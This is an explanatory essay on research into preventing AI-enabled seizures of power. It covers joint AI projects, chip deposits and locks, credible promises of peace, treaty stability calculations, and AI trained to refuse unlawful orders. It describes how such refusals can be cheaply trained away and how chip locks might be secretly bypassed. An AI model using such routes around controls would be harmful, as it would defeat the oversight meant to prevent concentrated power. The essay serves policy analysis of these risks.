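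A joint project would strengthen its members' checks on one another but weaken outsiders' checks on the project. A coalition with the whole chip supply chain and several strong armies would be much harder for anyone else to threaten. Forethought wants non-members to receive large benefits and credible reassurance that the project will respect their sovereignty. A share of the wealth could make people in those countries much better off, but it would not give their governments the power to stop anything the project did.

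Members would have to worry most about the country that hosts the data centres. If nearly all the chips were in the United States, an American president could seize them however the members voted. Spreading the chips among the members would reduce this risk, as would locks that need several members' approval to open. Forethought doesn't claim that a joint project is best overall, and in its 2024 essay it leaned against merging the Western projects.

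### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Members of a joint project would also have to decide what its AI should do if one member ordered it to attack another. They could train it to refuse illegal acts, whoever gives the order. This could restore some of the protection that human soldiers and officials provide when they refuse to take part in a coup.

Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their AI to behave. They compare this to proposals for treaty-following AI. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have proposed a more general version, law-following AI, which might, for example, refuse to help a president cancel an election.

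Developers can't yet make AI reliably refuse forbidden requests, and anyone with the weights can cheaply train the refusals away. Outsiders would therefore have to check that the AI in use was the one they had inspected. The AI would also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same rule. Even then, an army might use a new material or engine that the AI had invented for peaceful purposes, and an AI that avoided all such inventions would be of little use to science. A leader that controlled its legislature and courts could also make a seizure of power legal before ordering it.

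Governments may not want an AI that can refuse them. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a federal appeals court let the government blacklist the company for training Claude to refuse certain tasks. If that ruling stands, a developer that builds in refusals risks losing the army as a customer to a competitor that doesn't. A law requiring all government AI to refuse illegal orders would remove this disadvantage, but the executive branch would have to enforce the law against itself.

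### Promises that a rival could believe

A leader that won't give others control might still try to convince them that it will leave them alone. A rival most fears what Patell and Guest call "trampling", in which the leader uses its advantage to threaten the rival's survival. The commitment problem is severe here because a penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a much richer leader, and the leader's intentions may change with its government or its power.

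Patell and Guest therefore ask which costs would make a promise of peace believable. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 from trampling a rival.

| Signal | Example | What trampling would gain the leader | Would it still trample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 30 now, whatever happens later | An expensive goodwill programme | 100 | Yes |
| Pay 30 in instalments, whatever happens later | Upkeep of the same programme | 100 | Yes |
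| Lose 30 for breaking a promise | A public pledge | 70 | Yes |
| Forfeit a deposit of 30 | Chips held abroad | 70 | Yes |
| Forfeit a deposit of 120 | Many more chips held abroad | −20 | No |

Money the leader has already spent doesn't change what it will want to do later. An aggressive leader also has more reason than a peaceful one to spend money on looking restrained, because it gains more from avoiding an early attack. Only a loss that depends on the leader's later behaviour can restrain it, and that loss has to exceed what it would gain by trampling others.

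Chips could make a good deposit because the leader can keep using them. It would put them in a country it doesn't control and run its AI on them remotely. If the leader attacked someone, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But the deposit would have to grow with the leader's economy to stay large enough. A strong leader might also recapture the chips, although it would have to attack the host and the original victim at the same time.

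Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, and data centres that lose power automatically if their owner strikes first. Both depend on sensors that neither side can fool, and the leader could still secretly build weapons or data centres without these limits.

Weaker signals might be enough for an uncertain rival. Suppose it sees a 30% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the leader would get there first, and a 40% chance that the leader would then trample others. The combined risk is 6%. Tighter congressional control over covert action and first strikes, along with officials known for restraint, might persuade the rival to lower the last figure to 20%, which would cut the combined risk to 3%. If the rival would start a war at 5%, that reduction could prevent it.

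### Could the limits be abused or abandoned?

Governments that can stop a dangerous training run can also stop a competitor's. Ansari warns that leading AI companies could capture the rules, that oppressive governments could misuse chip registries, and that countries with little computing power would have little influence. Aarne and Petrie would put locks only on specialised AI chips, always let small clusters run freely, and require many states to agree to any new rule. Alternatively, chips that could only verify claims would give governments no new power to switch anything off. They would be safer for users but give outsiders less power over the leading institution.

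A lock could even create a dominant power. If one state secretly found a way around the lock, it could refuse to sign the repair and become the only state free of the rules. Aarne and Petrie accept that this possibility alone might make locks unacceptable to some important states.

Any of these limits could also delay useful work. MIRI's draft would restrict research into more capable general AI, including some that might lead to new medicines. A high training limit would affect only a few large companies, and everyone could keep using existing models. But as algorithms improved, governments would have to lower the limit, and it would start to affect universities and ordinary businesses. As this burden grew, countries would face more pressure to leave the treaty.

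States sometimes leave agreements that limit them. The United States withdrew from its 1972 missile-defence treaty with the Soviet Union in 2002, after giving the six months' notice the treaty required. Aarne and Petrie estimate that an AI agreement between two blocs could still hold under three conditions. Each side must value winning the race no more than 1.5 times as much as keeping the existing balance, the first to break the agreement must have no more than a 75% chance of winning, and both sides must believe that an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe.

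To see why the chance of winning matters, suppose the existing balance is worth 100 to each side, winning is worth 150, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −100. With a 10% risk of catastrophe and a 75% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worth about 91, so both sides should keep it. If the chance of winning rises to 90%, breaking it is worth about 112, which is more than the existing balance.

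Quick detection keeps that chance down, because the other side can start racing again almost at once. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on locks, which the honest side might need time to remove from its own chips. But quick detection helps only if the other side is close enough to compete. In this example, a leader whose chance of winning had passed about 81% would do better to leave the agreement, even if everyone noticed the same day.
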